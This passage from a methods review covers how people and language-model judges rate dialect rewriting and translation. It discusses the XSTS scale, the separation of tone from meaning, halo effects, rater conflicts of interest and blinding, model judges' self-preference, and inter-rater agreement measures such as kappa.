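### The XSTS scale

A single score is more informative when each point on the scale is described by what the rewriting has lost. Licht and colleagues designed such a scale, called XSTS (cross-lingual semantic textual similarity). They adapted it from an older scale for comparing sentences, which *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (2017) describes as running from 0 (no overlap in meaning) to 5 (equivalence).

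*Alexandria* (El Mekki, Magdy and colleagues, 2026) used XSTS to test how well language models translate English into Arabic dialects. Native speakers rated the models' translations for meaning on its five-point scale. The Alexandria dataset contains 107,000 conversational turns that volunteers from 13 Arab countries translated into their local varieties.

| Score | Label | State of the meaning |
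|---|---|---|
| 5 | Perfect | Identical, with every nuance and the tone intact |
| 4 | Good | Right at the core, with a slight nuance lost, such as *huge* becoming *big* |
| 3 | Acceptable | The main message comes across, but lesser details are missing or a little off |
| 2 | Poor | Something critical is missing or wrong, so the meaning is very different |
| 1 | Wrong | Unrelated to the source, contrary to it, or nonsense |

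The midpoint has a definite meaning, unlike "neutral" in Deas and colleagues' question. Raters still have to decide which details are critical, but Licht and colleagues give examples to help. A text that drops the detail that a Tuesday morning was rainy gets a 3, and one that changes the store where someone bought a book from Amazon to Barnes and Noble gets a 2.

A translation with the right content but the wrong tone can't get a 5, the top score on this scale. In Licht and colleagues' original version, a 4 and a 5 differ only in expression, which includes formality, style and emphasis. A study that uses this scale and also asks a separate question about tone therefore counts some losses of tone twice.

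El Mekki and colleagues also give raters conflicting instructions. An output must have the right tone to score 5 for meaning, but raters are told to ignore style. In the guidelines' worked example, a model that should have written Moroccan Arabic produces a correct translation in formal Modern Standard Arabic, and raters are to give it 5 for meaning and 1 or 2 for dialect. But formal Arabic in a casual chat changes the tone, so a rater who followed the description of a 5 would have to give a 4 for meaning.

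Merging the top two points removes the overlap. When Licht and colleagues tried this four-point version, raters agreed with each other more than when they used Direct Assessment, a common way of rating overall translation quality. Average agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.55 against 0.43. A later study with all five points also found higher agreement than with Direct Assessment.

Another limitation of XSTS for rewriting is that Licht and colleagues don't tell raters which text is the source. A rater who sees "a rainy Tuesday morning" beside "a Tuesday morning" can't know whether the translator dropped "rainy" or added it. Both errors get a 3, although many users would mind an addition more.

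Scores from two studies may not be comparable, even if both used XSTS. A translation in which birds fly into a nest instead of out of it gets a 2 under Licht and colleagues' instructions, while a contradiction gets a 1 under El Mekki and colleagues' wording.

### Labelling the kind of change

Doan and colleagues instead had a language model compare each message rewritten by PersonaFactory with its original and choose one of four labels. The model labelled about 2.4 million messages.

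| Label | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Same request | 74.0% |
| Added content | 18.5% |
| Dropped content | 4.1% |
| Changed scope | 3.5% |

These labels show that the rewriters added content far more often than they lost it, which a mean score can't show. The team then looked for the cause in a test on 800 prompts. Without an invented user to imitate, Ministral, one of the two rewriting models, still added content to 8.9 per cent of messages, while Gemma, the other, added none. The additions therefore came partly from the choice of model and not only from the invented users.

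A yes-or-no question would have missed most of these changes. Doan and colleagues also asked the same judge whether each rewriting kept the user's intent, and it answered yes for 91.5 per cent of the messages that the four-way label flagged. Neither answer is wrong, because a message can keep its main request and gain an extra condition. Researchers need to state whether they are counting kept requests or added conditions.

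A model assigned the labels, so two members of the team checked them by labelling 100 messages without seeing the model's choices. They agreed with each other but not with the model on nine messages, and the model's label was stricter on eight of those. Some of the apparent additions were unavoidable. One original message read only "Prepositions of place", which nobody can turn into a natural request without adding something. Short tweets and lyrics pose the same problem in dialect rewriting.

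The labels don't take tone into account. One rewritten message gained a sarcastic aside about parks that seem to have an education bureaucrat's approval, and the judge still chose "same request" because the chatbot's task was unchanged. Another gained an instruction to leave out extra "fluff", which the judge labelled as added content. Ignoring tone suits messages to a chatbot, where the request is most of the meaning, but it would suit tweets less well because sarcasm may be a tweet's whole point.

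### Why copying wins

The surest way to keep a text's meaning and tone is to change nothing, as Flan-T5's high scores for both suggest.

Doan and colleagues show the trade-off between style and meaning under more controlled conditions. They had one model rewrite the same 800 prompts, giving it four different amounts of information about the invented user, and a language model judged the rewrites. PersonaHub and SynthPAI are earlier formats for describing such users.

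| Description of the user | Length in words | Style adopted | Intent kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| PersonaHub format | 13 | 5.5% | 99.8% |
| SynthPAI format | 83 | 43.5% | 98.0% |
| PersonaFactory format | 280 | 69.2% | 96.1% |

Judged by the last column alone, the best rewriter is the one that barely changes the text. The richer description did only slightly worse, though, and almost all of the difference came from prompts that the model also had to translate into another language.

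A model can also score well on meaning without copying, by falling back on a variety it knows better. In El Mekki and colleagues' ratings for Mauritania, Aya Expanse had the highest mean of the six systems for meaning (3.64) and the lowest for dialect and fluency (2.04, close to the scale point for formal Arabic). Gemini 3 Flash scored 3.13 for meaning and 3.01 for dialect and fluency. The ratings for Sudan, from a single evaluator, follow the same pattern. In most of the other countries, Gemini 3 Flash scored higher than Aya Expanse on both questions, so a model can write better dialect without losing meaning.

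Studies therefore need to report meaning scores alongside scores for dialect match. The share of texts that pass both tests is even more informative. In PersonaFactory as a whole, 96.6 per cent of messages kept the user's intent, 67.1 per cent adopted the style, and 64.9 per cent did both.

The dialect-match score doesn't always reveal that a model copied its source. It did when Flan-T5 wrote mainstream English and scored well below humans, but when Flan-T5 wrote AAL, the gap was only 0.2 points. In one case it returned the mainstream text word for word, and raters gave it 5 out of 5 on all four questions, including resemblance to AAL. That rating is understandable, because many AAL speakers could have said the same sentence, but it means that a study of rewriting into AAL also needs a direct measure of how much the model changed. *Evaluating Synthetic Data Generation from User Generated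 Text* (Chim, Ive and Liakata) treats distance from the source as a separate goal alongside keeping meaning and style, because a near copy of someone's post can identify its author. For dialect rewriting, the share of outputs identical to their source would be a useful start.

Copying a sentence unchanged can also fail to keep its meaning. The AAL sentence "It used to be broken controllers" means that there used to be broken controllers. Flan-T5 returned the same sentence as its mainstream English version, and raters gave it only 1.5 for meaning, presumably because *it* doesn't have that use in mainstream English. GPT-3 made the same mistake in "It used to be malfunctioning controllers" but received 4.5. The two scores might have been closer if raters had been told to read each rewriting as a speaker of the target variety would.

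### What tone covers

Tone preservation is how fully a rewriting keeps the attitude, emotion and formality of the source text. Attitude is the speaker's stance towards the subject, such as contempt or admiration. Emotion is the feeling expressed and its strength; "I'm furious" expresses stronger anger than "I'm a bit annoyed". Formality is the fit between the language and the occasion; *children* is more formal than *kids*. Politeness, which concerns the person addressed, is closely related to formality but can vary independently. "Kindly leave my house" is more formal and more polite than "get out of my house", but it can be just as angry.

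Deas and colleagues describe the tone rating in their paper as covering tone "or other aspects beyond meaning", which includes everything except the content. The raters had no definition of tone, so one could have judged emotion and another formality.

Formality is the hardest part of tone to separate from dialect. Many readers associate mainstream English with schools and offices, so a mainstream version of a casual AAL remark may strike them as more formal even if the rewriter chose the most casual wording available. Raters need to know whether to compare the rewriting directly with the source or judge how casual it is for its own variety. Judging it within its own variety is fairer, because a direct comparison penalises a model for changing the dialect as instructed.

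The wording can still be more formal than the task requires. In one AAL source text, the speaker wants to know "what the fuck really going on", which GPT-4 turned into "what is truly happening". Mainstream English has plenty of casual ways to say this, and the annotator's version kept the swearing.

### Is lost profanity a loss of tone or of meaning?

In that example, the swear word only adds force. GPT-4's version keeps the facts but loses the speaker's frustrated tone.

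The same source text also contains an example of lost meaning. The speaker uses a form of the N-word to refer to himself or herself, in a phrase that the annotator rewrote as "let me know". GPT-4 removed the word and wrote "inform someone", which leaves out that the speaker is the one who wants the information. Deas and colleagues note that linguists have documented how often people who don't speak AAL misunderstand the grammar of these words.

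It is less clear how raters treat removed profanity in practice. The table gives the full results of Deas and colleagues' comparison between texts with and without offensive words. Each number is how far a system's mean score in mainstream English fell below its score in AAL, so a negative number means the mainstream score was higher.

| System | Meaning, with offensive words | Meaning, without | Tone, with offensive words | Tone, without |
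|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.08 | −0.02 | −0.12 | −0.14 |
| Flan-T5, fine-tuned | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-3 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.19 | −0.04 |
| ChatGPT | 0.11 | 0.20 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| GPT-4 | 1.29 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.47 |

GPT-4 is the best test of whether raters treated the removal of offensive words as a loss of tone, because it removed most of them when writing mainstream English but only about 20 per cent when writing AAL. Its gap in tone between the two varieties is smaller for texts with such words, though it should be larger if raters had treated their removal as a loss of tone. Its gap in meaning more than doubles for these texts. For Flan-T5, both gaps grow. ChatGPT removed about as much profanity as GPT-4 did when writing mainstream English, but it also removed around half when writing AAL, so comparing its two varieties can't show much about how raters treated the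 removal.

These figures are rough. The overall means imply that only about a fifth of the 100 sampled texts contained offensive words, and those texts may have been harder to translate for other reasons, such as more slang. Individual examples are also mixed. For "that shit be crazy, they 'posed to protect us", ChatGPT and GPT-4 dropped the swear word and both scored 4.5 for meaning and tone, the same as the annotator's version, which kept it. Perhaps *crazy* and *insane* conveyed enough of the anger.

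It is probably best for raters to lower only the tone score when a rewriting removes a word that just adds force or attitude. If the word names a person or thing, or changes what the sentence claims, they should lower the meaning score as well.

### A reference scale for formality

Defining tone for raters may help them judge it. Ranade's 2025 MIT thesis, *An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for the Assessment of Subjective Qualities*, studied how well people and language models judge formality and write text at an intended level of formality. Both did significantly better when they had a reference scale, which Ranade had revised several times after trial runs. People generally did better than the models, which tended to err on the formal side.

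Some of this improvement in agreement is expected, because raters who share a scale should give more similar answers even if its levels don't match what readers ordinarily mean by formality. Closer agreement is still useful for a rewriting study, where the question is usually whether the level has changed. But if all the scale's examples come from mainstream English, raters could place every AAL text near the informal end. A study of AAL would need examples of formal and casual language in both varieties.

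Formality is probably the easiest part of tone to put on a scale, because it runs from low to high and has familiar examples at both ends. Sarcasm, affection and resentment don't fall on a single scale, so raters could first name the main attitude in the source text and then say whether the rewriting keeps it.

### Do raters keep the questions apart?

Even with good definitions, separate questions about meaning and tone are useful only if raters answer them separately. The mean scores published by Deas and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they do. Across ten pairs of means, one for each of the five sources of text in each variety, the correlation between meaning and tone is 0.92, so sources that scored well on one nearly always scored well on the other.

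One possible cause is the halo effect, in which a rater's impression of one quality affects their ratings of others. A rater who finds a sentence clumsy, or suspects that a machine wrote it, may mark it down on every quality.

One of the printed examples looks like a halo effect. A person wrote "Somebody going get bust for them new breads" in AAL, and an annotator rewrote it as a mainstream sentence about somebody getting robbed for new money. Raters who compared the two gave the original AAL sentence 1 for human-likeness, 2 for dialect match, 1 for meaning and 1 for tone. The low meaning score is particularly odd because the annotator wrote the mainstream sentence to mean the same thing.

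Another example is harder to explain from the wording. For the source text about Juice and the cracked heads, the annotator wrote "Now they're saying that juice left some heads cracked" and Flan-T5 wrote "Now they say juice left some heads cracked". The annotator's version scored 1.5 for meaning and 2.5 for tone, while Flan-T5's scored 5 for both. Raters had also judged the annotator's sentence much more likely to be a model's work (1.5 for human-likeness, against 3.5), and that suspicion may have lowered its meaning and tone scores. But different people may have rated the two sentences, and one may have been harsher.

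Neither example is typical. Deas and colleagues chose many of the printed examples because a model had outscored the human text, so these over-represent cases where the ratings of the human text went wrong.

A rater could also have given all four low scores honestly, judging each question separately. The first example uses *bust* for robbed, *breads* for money and *press* for desperate, and a rater from another region might not know these words. Someone who can't understand a text can't confirm that it keeps the meaning or tone, and may reasonably take it for a machine's garbled output.

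One mistake can also damage both meaning and tone. When Flan-T5 changed "they 'posed to protect us" to "they're trying to protect us", it replaced an accusation with something close to an excuse. Raters rightly gave the rewriting 1 for both meaning and tone.

The correlation of 0.92 is weaker evidence than it seems for a further reason, which is that averaging removes most of the differences between single ratings. Suppose that systems differ in general quality with a variance of 0.1, and that this quality raises or lowers both scores equally. Suppose also that everything else about a text adds an unrelated variance of 1.0 to each score. Then the correlation between meaning and tone is

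- 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 1.0) = 0.09 for single texts
- 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 1.0 ÷ 100) = 0.91 for means over 100 texts.

The raters in this example keep the two questions almost completely apart, and the means still rise and fall together.

Other results suggest that Deas and colleagues' raters did distinguish at least some of the questions. Across the same ten means, meaning has a correlation of −0.43 with dialect match and 0.28 with human-likeness. A general impression that influenced every answer should have made both correlations clearly positive. Raters also gave the annotator's sentence about buying groceries for a nuclear winter a 2 for meaning and a 5 for tone. If there is a halo effect, it mostly links meaning and tone, which nobody had defined for the raters.

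Blaschke, Winkler and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation*, calculated such a correlation from single ratings. Three native speakers of German rated how well a speech recognition program had turned spoken dialect into written Standard German. On average, the correlation between a rater's own scores for meaning and fluency was 0.73. The correlation between two raters' scores for meaning was 0.76, so a rater's fluency score predicted their meaning score almost as well as another rater's meaning score did. A halo effect could explain this, but so could errors that damage both meaning and fluency. In one sentence, the program transcribed the dialect verb for "spread out" as a noun meaning "swarmers", which made the sentence ungrammatical and obscured its meaning.

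Researchers can test for a halo effect by introducing errors into good rewritings. They could change one fact in each of some rewritings without altering the tone, and change only the tone in others. If the tone scores fall when only a fact has changed, the raters are letting meaning affect their judgment of tone.

They can also reduce the risk in advance. Raters could score every text for meaning in one pass and return on another day to score tone, without seeing their earlier answers. This doubles the reading, and raters may remember the texts. Raters don't need the source text to judge dialect match and human-likeness, so they could answer those questions before seeing it. Doan and colleagues go further and put each question in its own part of the form, with its own messages. This prevents an impression of one message from affecting several ratings of it, but then nobody can check whether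 the messages with the best style were the ones that lost meaning.

Using different people for each question is the strongest safeguard, since one rater's mood or suspicion can't affect the scores on more than one question. It is expensive for a variety like AAL, because each extra question would need another group of raters who know the variety well. A cheaper compromise is to have one group answer all the questions and a second group answer only one of them for a sample of the texts. If meaning and tone scores are much more closely related within one person's answers than between two people's, a halo effect is one likely reason, though a rater who misunderstood the source text would produce the same pattern.

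## Who may rate what: conflicts of interest and blinding

Few people both know a variety such as AAL well enough to rate it and have the time, so researchers often recruit raters who already work on the study. Deas and colleagues' raters had also written the human baseline for mainstream English. Such raters can be highly competent and still have a reason to prefer one score to another.

### Kinds of conflict

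A rater has a conflict of interest if something other than the text gives them a reason to score it higher or lower. This can bias even an honest rater's scores, and the rater may not notice.

| Connection | How it can change a score | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the text | The rater finds their own wording clear, or remembers writing it | Nobody rates their own text |
| Wrote a rival version | The rater treats their own solution as the correct one | Nobody rates any version of a text they rewrote |
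| Built the system | The rater gains if the system does well | Outside raters and hidden labels |
| Depends on the investigators | A student or employee wants to please, or feels unable to refuse | Recruitment from elsewhere |
| Knows the hypothesis | The rater expects a difference and reads it into the texts | Explaining the task but not the expected result |

Unlike a conflict of interest, familiarity with the source text gives a rater knowledge but no stake in the score. Someone who grew up in an AAL speaker's neighbourhood can better tell what the speaker meant. But they may also understand a vague rewriting only because they already know what it should say, which can distort their rating. Researchers can deal with this without excluding anyone by telling raters whose understanding to judge by.

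Raters who know the material well often also have a conflict of interest. For *Explaining Relationships Among Research Papers* (2024), computer scientists rated machine-written literature reviews for their own published papers or for papers close to their work. Few outsiders could have known the cited papers as well. But the researchers had recruited their own colleagues, and an expert who chose their own paper had probably helped write its real literature review, a rival to the machine-written versions.

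*Deep Academic Survey* (2026) states unusually clearly that its three human evaluators were independent. None of them was an author or belonged to the authors' laboratory or a collaborating team. None had helped build the system, generate the texts or run the automatic evaluation.

### The rule against rating one's own texts

Deas and colleagues let nobody rate any version of a text they had rewritten. This rule matters most for human-likeness, because people who remember writing a sentence know that a person wrote it. If the team had instead drawn two of the four annotators at random for each text, a quarter of the ratings for the mainstream baseline would have come from the people who wrote the texts. If these annotators had recognised their sentences and given them a 5, while the other ratings still averaged 3.82, the baseline would have risen to about 4.1. The gap between GPT-4 and the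 baseline would have nearly doubled, from 0.3 to 0.6 points.

The rule also stops annotators from using their own wording as the standard. The annotator who rewrote *juvi* as "juvenile" might well have marked ChatGPT's "juvenile detention" as a mistake, although both readings are possible. Another AAL speaker is freer to accept either.

When the models write AAL, the source text is an annotator's mainstream sentence, so the rule has the drawback of excluding the person who knows best what that sentence means.

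How much people favour their own work in practice is unclear. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each answer. At least a month later, the same four judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations made sense, with the names removed. Annotators approved 88.6 per cent of their own explanations, while a majority of the other three approved 82.8 per cent.

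This difference may come from comparing one person's vote with a majority of three, rather than from mild favouritism. If every explanation with a majority had all three votes, and every other explanation had one, the average colleague would have approved 88.5 per cent, almost exactly the share that annotators approved of their own. The annotators also withheld approval from 221 of their own explanations, so people can criticise their own work after a delay.

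Deas and colleagues' rule doesn't make the raters independent. There were only four annotators, so each read mainstream versions by the other three, whose habits of wording they may have known. The annotators also worked for the project, at $18 to $27 an hour, though none is an author of the paper. They probably knew that the team was investigating bias against AAL, which could have led them to expect poor AAL from the models. Any such expectation wasn't strong enough to decide the results, since they scored ChatGPT and GPT-4 slightly higher than genuine AAL for dialect match.

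### Sharing out the texts

The rule also creates a statistical problem, because who may rate a text depends on who rewrote it. For example, suppose four raters, A to D, have each rewritten 25 of 100 texts. If every text needs two ratings, there are 200 ratings to assign, or 50 per rater. The table shows a balanced way to assign them.

| Texts rewritten by | Ratings by A | Ratings by B | Ratings by C | Ratings by D |
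|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (25 texts) | 0 | 17 | 17 | 16 |
| B (25 texts) | 16 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| C (25 texts) | 17 | 16 | 0 | 17 |
| D (25 texts) | 17 | 17 | 16 | 0 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The pairs of raters are balanced as well. Of the texts that A rewrote, B and C judge nine together, B and D judge eight, and C and D judge eight.

Suppose that all the texts are equally good but A's ratings are 0.6 points lower than the other raters'. A gives 50 of the 150 ratings for the texts that B, C and D rewrote, so the average for those texts falls by 0.6 × 50 ÷ 150 = 0.2 points. A doesn't rate A's own texts, so their average doesn't fall. A's texts therefore look 0.2 points better than the rest, and a reader could wrongly conclude that A is the best rewriter.

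Some texts have too few eligible raters. All four of Deas and colleagues' annotators rewrote the same 72 texts, mainly so that the team could compare their versions. Since annotators may not rate texts they rewrote, none of them could rate these. The 72 texts would have been unsuitable anyway, because the team trained Flan-T5 on them. Each pair of annotators also rewrote some other texts in common, which only the remaining two could rate. If a study needs ratings of texts that every annotator has rewritten, it has to recruit raters who do no rewriting.

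### Judging every version of a text

A's severity doesn't affect comparisons between systems if the same two raters judge every version of a text. If A and B judge the versions by a person, Flan-T5, GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, A's severity lowers each version's mean by 0.3 points, so the differences between the means stay the same.

If researchers hand out the versions separately, A might give 35 per cent of the ratings for one system and 15 per cent of those for another. The first system then looks 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 points worse than the second. A statistical correction for severity can remove some of this difference afterwards, but avoiding it is simpler.

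In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested whether machine translation rankings are more replicable when one rater judges all the translations of a document. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English-German and 13 English-Chinese systems, and the researchers drew many smaller simulated studies from these ratings. For each design, they calculated how often a second study reproduced the order of every pair of systems that had differed significantly in the first. In the English-German data, this happened about twice as often when one rater judged all the translations of a document as when translations were assigned freely.

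A third design gave each rater the same number of outputs from every system, but from different documents. It also helped a great deal, though usually less. It cancels out a rater's overall severity, but not their dislike of a particular subject or kind of source text.

None of these designs helps if a rater dislikes one system's style. If rater A can't stand respellings such as *errythang*, ChatGPT loses points whenever A judges one of its texts that contains them. The best protection is to spread the work over more raters, so that one person's taste counts for less.

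Judging every version is also tiring. Each rater in the example would read 250 versions in each variety and answer four questions about each, which makes 1,000 answers per variety. Earlier versions can also influence the ratings of later ones, an effect researchers call carry-over. A rater who has just read "he's high" will notice that Flan-T5's "he faded" leaves the phrase unexplained, but might have accepted it if it had come first. Similarly, a mediocre rewriting can seem good after a very bad one.

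Random order spreads carry-over evenly across systems but doesn't remove it. Suppose the first version of each text gains 0.3 points because the rater has nothing to compare it with. If one of five systems always comes first, it gets the whole advantage, whereas in random order each system gains 0.06 points on average. Researchers can also put the versions of a text in different sessions, though raters may still remember a striking lyric.

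In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), each rater judged the translations of ten anonymous systems in a different random order. The study used separate groups of professional translators for two of its rating methods. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) instead had the same three people judge each translation in all three of its rating formats. This prevents differences between raters from distorting the comparison of formats, but raters who find an error in one format may remember it in the next.

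### Hiding who wrote a text

Blinding means hiding from raters who or what produced a text. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) measured the effect of not blinding raters, using a task close to dialect rewriting. The French writer Raymond Queneau told one banal story in 99 styles. Haverals and Martin had GPT-4 retell it in 30 of them, including Cockney. They asked 556 people and 13 language models which matched the named style better, GPT-4's version or an English translation of Queneau's.

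| Labels on the two versions | People who chose GPT-4's version | Models' choices of GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The texts were the same whatever the labels, and raters were randomly assigned to see different labels, so the difference between the results with correct and swapped labels shows the labels' effect. This was 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for the models. GPT-4's versions had a small but significant lead among people who saw no labels, but no lead among those who saw correct labels.

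Raters who only suspect that AI wrote a text may be affected in the same way as raters who are told so. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), an experiment with Czech poems, readers gave poems an average of 1.6 for imaginativeness when they thought AI had written them and 2.5 when they thought a person had. The poems that AI had actually written scored about as well as the human ones or better. This is weaker evidence about cause, because readers may have attributed the poems they disliked to AI, but it is still a reason to ask about authorship separately from the other questions, as Doan and colleagues did. Deas and colleagues asked about authorship first, which prompted raters to consider whether a machine had written the text before they scored its meaning.

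Raters can also recognise the source of an unlabelled text from clues in it. Deas and colleagues' annotators had instructions to keep profanity when they wrote mainstream English, so when they acted as raters they had reason to suspect that a colleague had written any version with the swearing intact.

The human-likeness scores fit this suspicion. Among texts with offensive words, the annotators' mainstream versions scored 0.70 points higher than genuine AAL, compared with 0.06 points higher among other texts. GPT-4 removed most of the profanity when it wrote mainstream English, but not when it wrote AAL. Its mainstream versions scored 0.33 points lower than its AAL among texts with offensive words, but 0.50 points higher among the others. However, only about twenty texts had offensive words, and readers with no link to the project might also expect a chatbot not to swear.

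Removing clues about who wrote a text may change what raters are judging. For *LLM-REVal* (2025), 13 people, three of them co-authors of the study, assessed pairs of research papers, one by a person and one by a language model. The team hid the authorship and removed figures, references and appendices that could have revealed it. The team warns that some papers, especially the human ones, may have seemed incomplete as a result.

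In a dialect study, features such as spelling and swearing can reveal a text's source, but researchers have to keep them because they are part of what raters judge. Researchers can instead ask raters at the end which texts they thought they recognised, and check whether the results change without those ratings.

### Model judges and their own output

Hiding names also fails to make a language model impartial about its own text. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the names hidden and the order random. For each answer, the team calculated

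self-preference = average rank from the seven other models − rank from the model that wrote it.

The bias is measured as the number of places higher a model ranks its own answer than the other models do on average. If the others put an answer fourth on average and its own model puts it third, the bias is 1. The average was 1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers. Revealing the names reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places, so the models were probably responding to something in the text, such as wording they were likely to produce themselves.

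Some apparent self-preference is actually poor judgement, since a model that answers a question badly may also be bad at telling good answers to it from poor ones. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took cases in which a judge's own answer was the worse of two and replaced it with a similarly inferior answer from another model. The judges often chose the substitute as well. On average, poor judgement of this kind explained 89.6 per cent of the self-preference the team measured when repeating four earlier studies.

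The unexplained part was larger for some stronger models. On one set of open-ended tasks, it was zero or slightly negative for the three smallest Qwen 2.5 models, but 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 percentage points for the next three sizes. Current models are far stronger than any of these, so the reassuring average may not apply to them.

Random error can't explain Ansari and colleagues' result. A judge that ranked at random would put its own answer in the middle on average, which would help a model with weak answers and harm one with strong answers. These effects would cancel out over all eight models. Shared mistakes could explain part of the result, since a model that makes a factual error in its answer will probably miss it when judging that answer.

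Not all studies find self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports no significant self-preference among ten models after controlling for the quality of the material and differences between judges. The cause of any self-preference hardly matters when choosing a judge, because a model that misses its own mistakes is as unsuitable as one that favours its own style.

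Doan and colleagues did not let Gemma judge whether texts were human or machine-written, because it had done some of the rewriting. In another test, though, Gemma and three other models compared two of Gemma's rewritings of the same message, one based on a full PersonaFactory profile and one on the shorter SynthPAI description. Gemma preferred the full-profile version in 83.5 per cent of cases, and the other three judges preferred it in 71.0 to 82.5 per cent. A general preference for its own wording would not have favoured either version, because Gemma had written both.

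Excluding the model that wrote a text from judging it may not be enough. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies in which model judges favoured models from their own family or models that behave similarly. Doan and colleagues' human-or-machine test also avoids judges from the same family, since none of its four model judges comes from the developers of the two rewriting models, Gemma and Ministral.

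Researchers may also use a model judge without knowing it. An online rater may paste the texts into a chatbot and submit its scores as their own, and the same chatbot may have written some of the texts. Supervised sessions make this harder, but they are easiest to arrange with people the researchers already know.

### Small speech communities

Doan and colleagues excluded anyone "in a dependency relationship" with the investigators, which would normally cover their students and employees. The study information lists this rule under voluntary participation, so it is probably meant mainly to protect people who would find it hard to refuse. It also keeps out raters who want to please a supervisor.

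The rule doesn't exclude friends or people who know what the investigators hope to find. All participants read that the system should reflect how diverse people write "while preserving meaning", and Part A labels the two texts as the original and the rewrite. Participants need to know the purpose of a study before they consent, but here the description also reveals the desired result.

Finding independent raters was difficult. Seven of the nine languages in the interim results had only one rater each. Doan and colleagues explain that native speakers of most of these languages are scarce on the platforms where researchers recruit online workers, and that several paid raters per language would have cost too much. Their overview of similar work includes a dataset in five European languages that had no outside raters, only an audit by one of its authors.

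Researchers can hire independent raters for AAL, as *My LLM might Mimic AAE* shows with its 228 annotators. But in a small speech community, everyone who can judge a text may know the project or each other. If researchers exclude everyone with a connection, the remaining raters may be impartial but unable to tell good language from bad.

Küpers (2026), in *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark*, proposes to use connected raters and limit the resulting bias. The benchmark will test how well AI systems translate between English and two written varieties of Oshiwambo, a group of closely related Bantu varieties in Namibia and Angola. For each variety, five to ten native speakers will rate each of 50 items for meaning and fluency. They will come from about 40 volunteers already involved with Ongiini AI, the Namibian project behind the benchmark, which runs a WhatsApp assistant. Küpers acknowledges that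 these volunteers are mostly supporters of the project and that this is a real selection bias. The plan has several safeguards:

- Raters see only "Translation A" and "Translation B", in random order.
- Each session includes five to ten translations already known to be good or bad, so that the organisers can exclude raters who misjudge them.
- The published results describe the raters as a group, including how many regularly use the assistant.
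- One or two outside academics also rate the translations if possible, and the project reports agreement with and without them.

The ratings are due in early 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well this works. Hiding the systems' names should prevent favouritism towards a particular company. Shared enthusiasm is harder to remove, because supporters of an AI project may be pleased with any passable Oshiwambo from a machine and score every system half a point too high. The ranking would not change, since every score would rise equally, but the scores would be poor evidence that the best system is good enough for uses such as health information.

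The test translations would identify a volunteer who approves of everything. They could also exclude someone just for speaking differently from whoever decided which translations were good, so it would help to choose examples that speakers from several regions agree on.

Volunteers will also review the human reference translations, so some could end up rating a system's version of a sentence after suggesting their own translation. With about 40 people available, the project could probably apply Deas and colleagues' rule and give those sentences to other volunteers.

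The outside academics are potentially the best safeguard, but it is more useful to compare the groups' ratings for each system than their overall agreement. If volunteers rate every system more generously, the groups will seem to disagree even though they rank the systems identically. A gap for only one system would be more worrying, and could arise, for example, if regular users had grown used to the style of the model behind the assistant.

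The outsiders may also have a conflict of interest. Küpers suggests recruiting them from Namibian universities or from Masakhane, a network of researchers who develop language technology for African languages, but Masakhane's translation models are also invited to compete in the benchmark.

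## Agreement between raters

Even impartial raters who know a dialect well can give the same text different scores. Agreement is how closely different raters' scores for the same text match, and it shows how much a result depends on who did the rating. Deas and colleagues did not report agreement for their ratings, which is common. *Agreement is overrated* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2019) surveyed 135 papers from 2008 to 2018 in which people evaluated generated text, and only 24 reported agreement.

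### Exact agreement and chance

The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of texts to which two raters give the same score. Agreement within one point also counts neighbouring scores, such as a 4 and a 5. Both are easy to understand, but neither corrects for chance agreement. Two raters who only use 4 and 5 will always agree within one point, even if they choose between the two scores at random.

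Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for luck when two people have rated the same texts:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed share of exact matches, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance if each rater gave each answer as often as they actually did, but without regard to the texts. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

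Doan and colleagues had two German speakers judge the same ten messages as written by a person or a model. They agreed on eight, so the observed agreement, Pₒ, is 0.8. The published counts imply that each rater answered "human" six times. By chance, both would say "human" for 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the messages and "model" for 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The expected agreement, Pₑ, is therefore 0.52, and kappa is 0.28 ÷ 0.48 = 0.58. Two Vietnamese speakers agreed on six of their ten messages, with a kappa of 0.20.

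The German raters agreed with each other more than the other pair did, but they were no more accurate. In each language, 12 of the 20 judgements were correct, assuming every message from the public chat log had a human author. The German raters both misjudged three messages, and kappa counts these shared errors as agreement.

### Weighted kappa and scores bunched at the top

Ordinary kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. In its most common form it uses squared differences:

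weighted κ = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

Dₒ is the average squared difference between the two raters' scores for the same text, so a three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap. Dₑ is what that average would be if each rater's scores were shuffled among the texts.

The table shows the figures that Doan and colleagues report for their three five-point questions.

| Language and question | Texts | Exact agreement | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
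|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, meaning | 10 | 60% | 90% | 0.077 |
| German, style | 10 | 40% | 100% | 0.455 |
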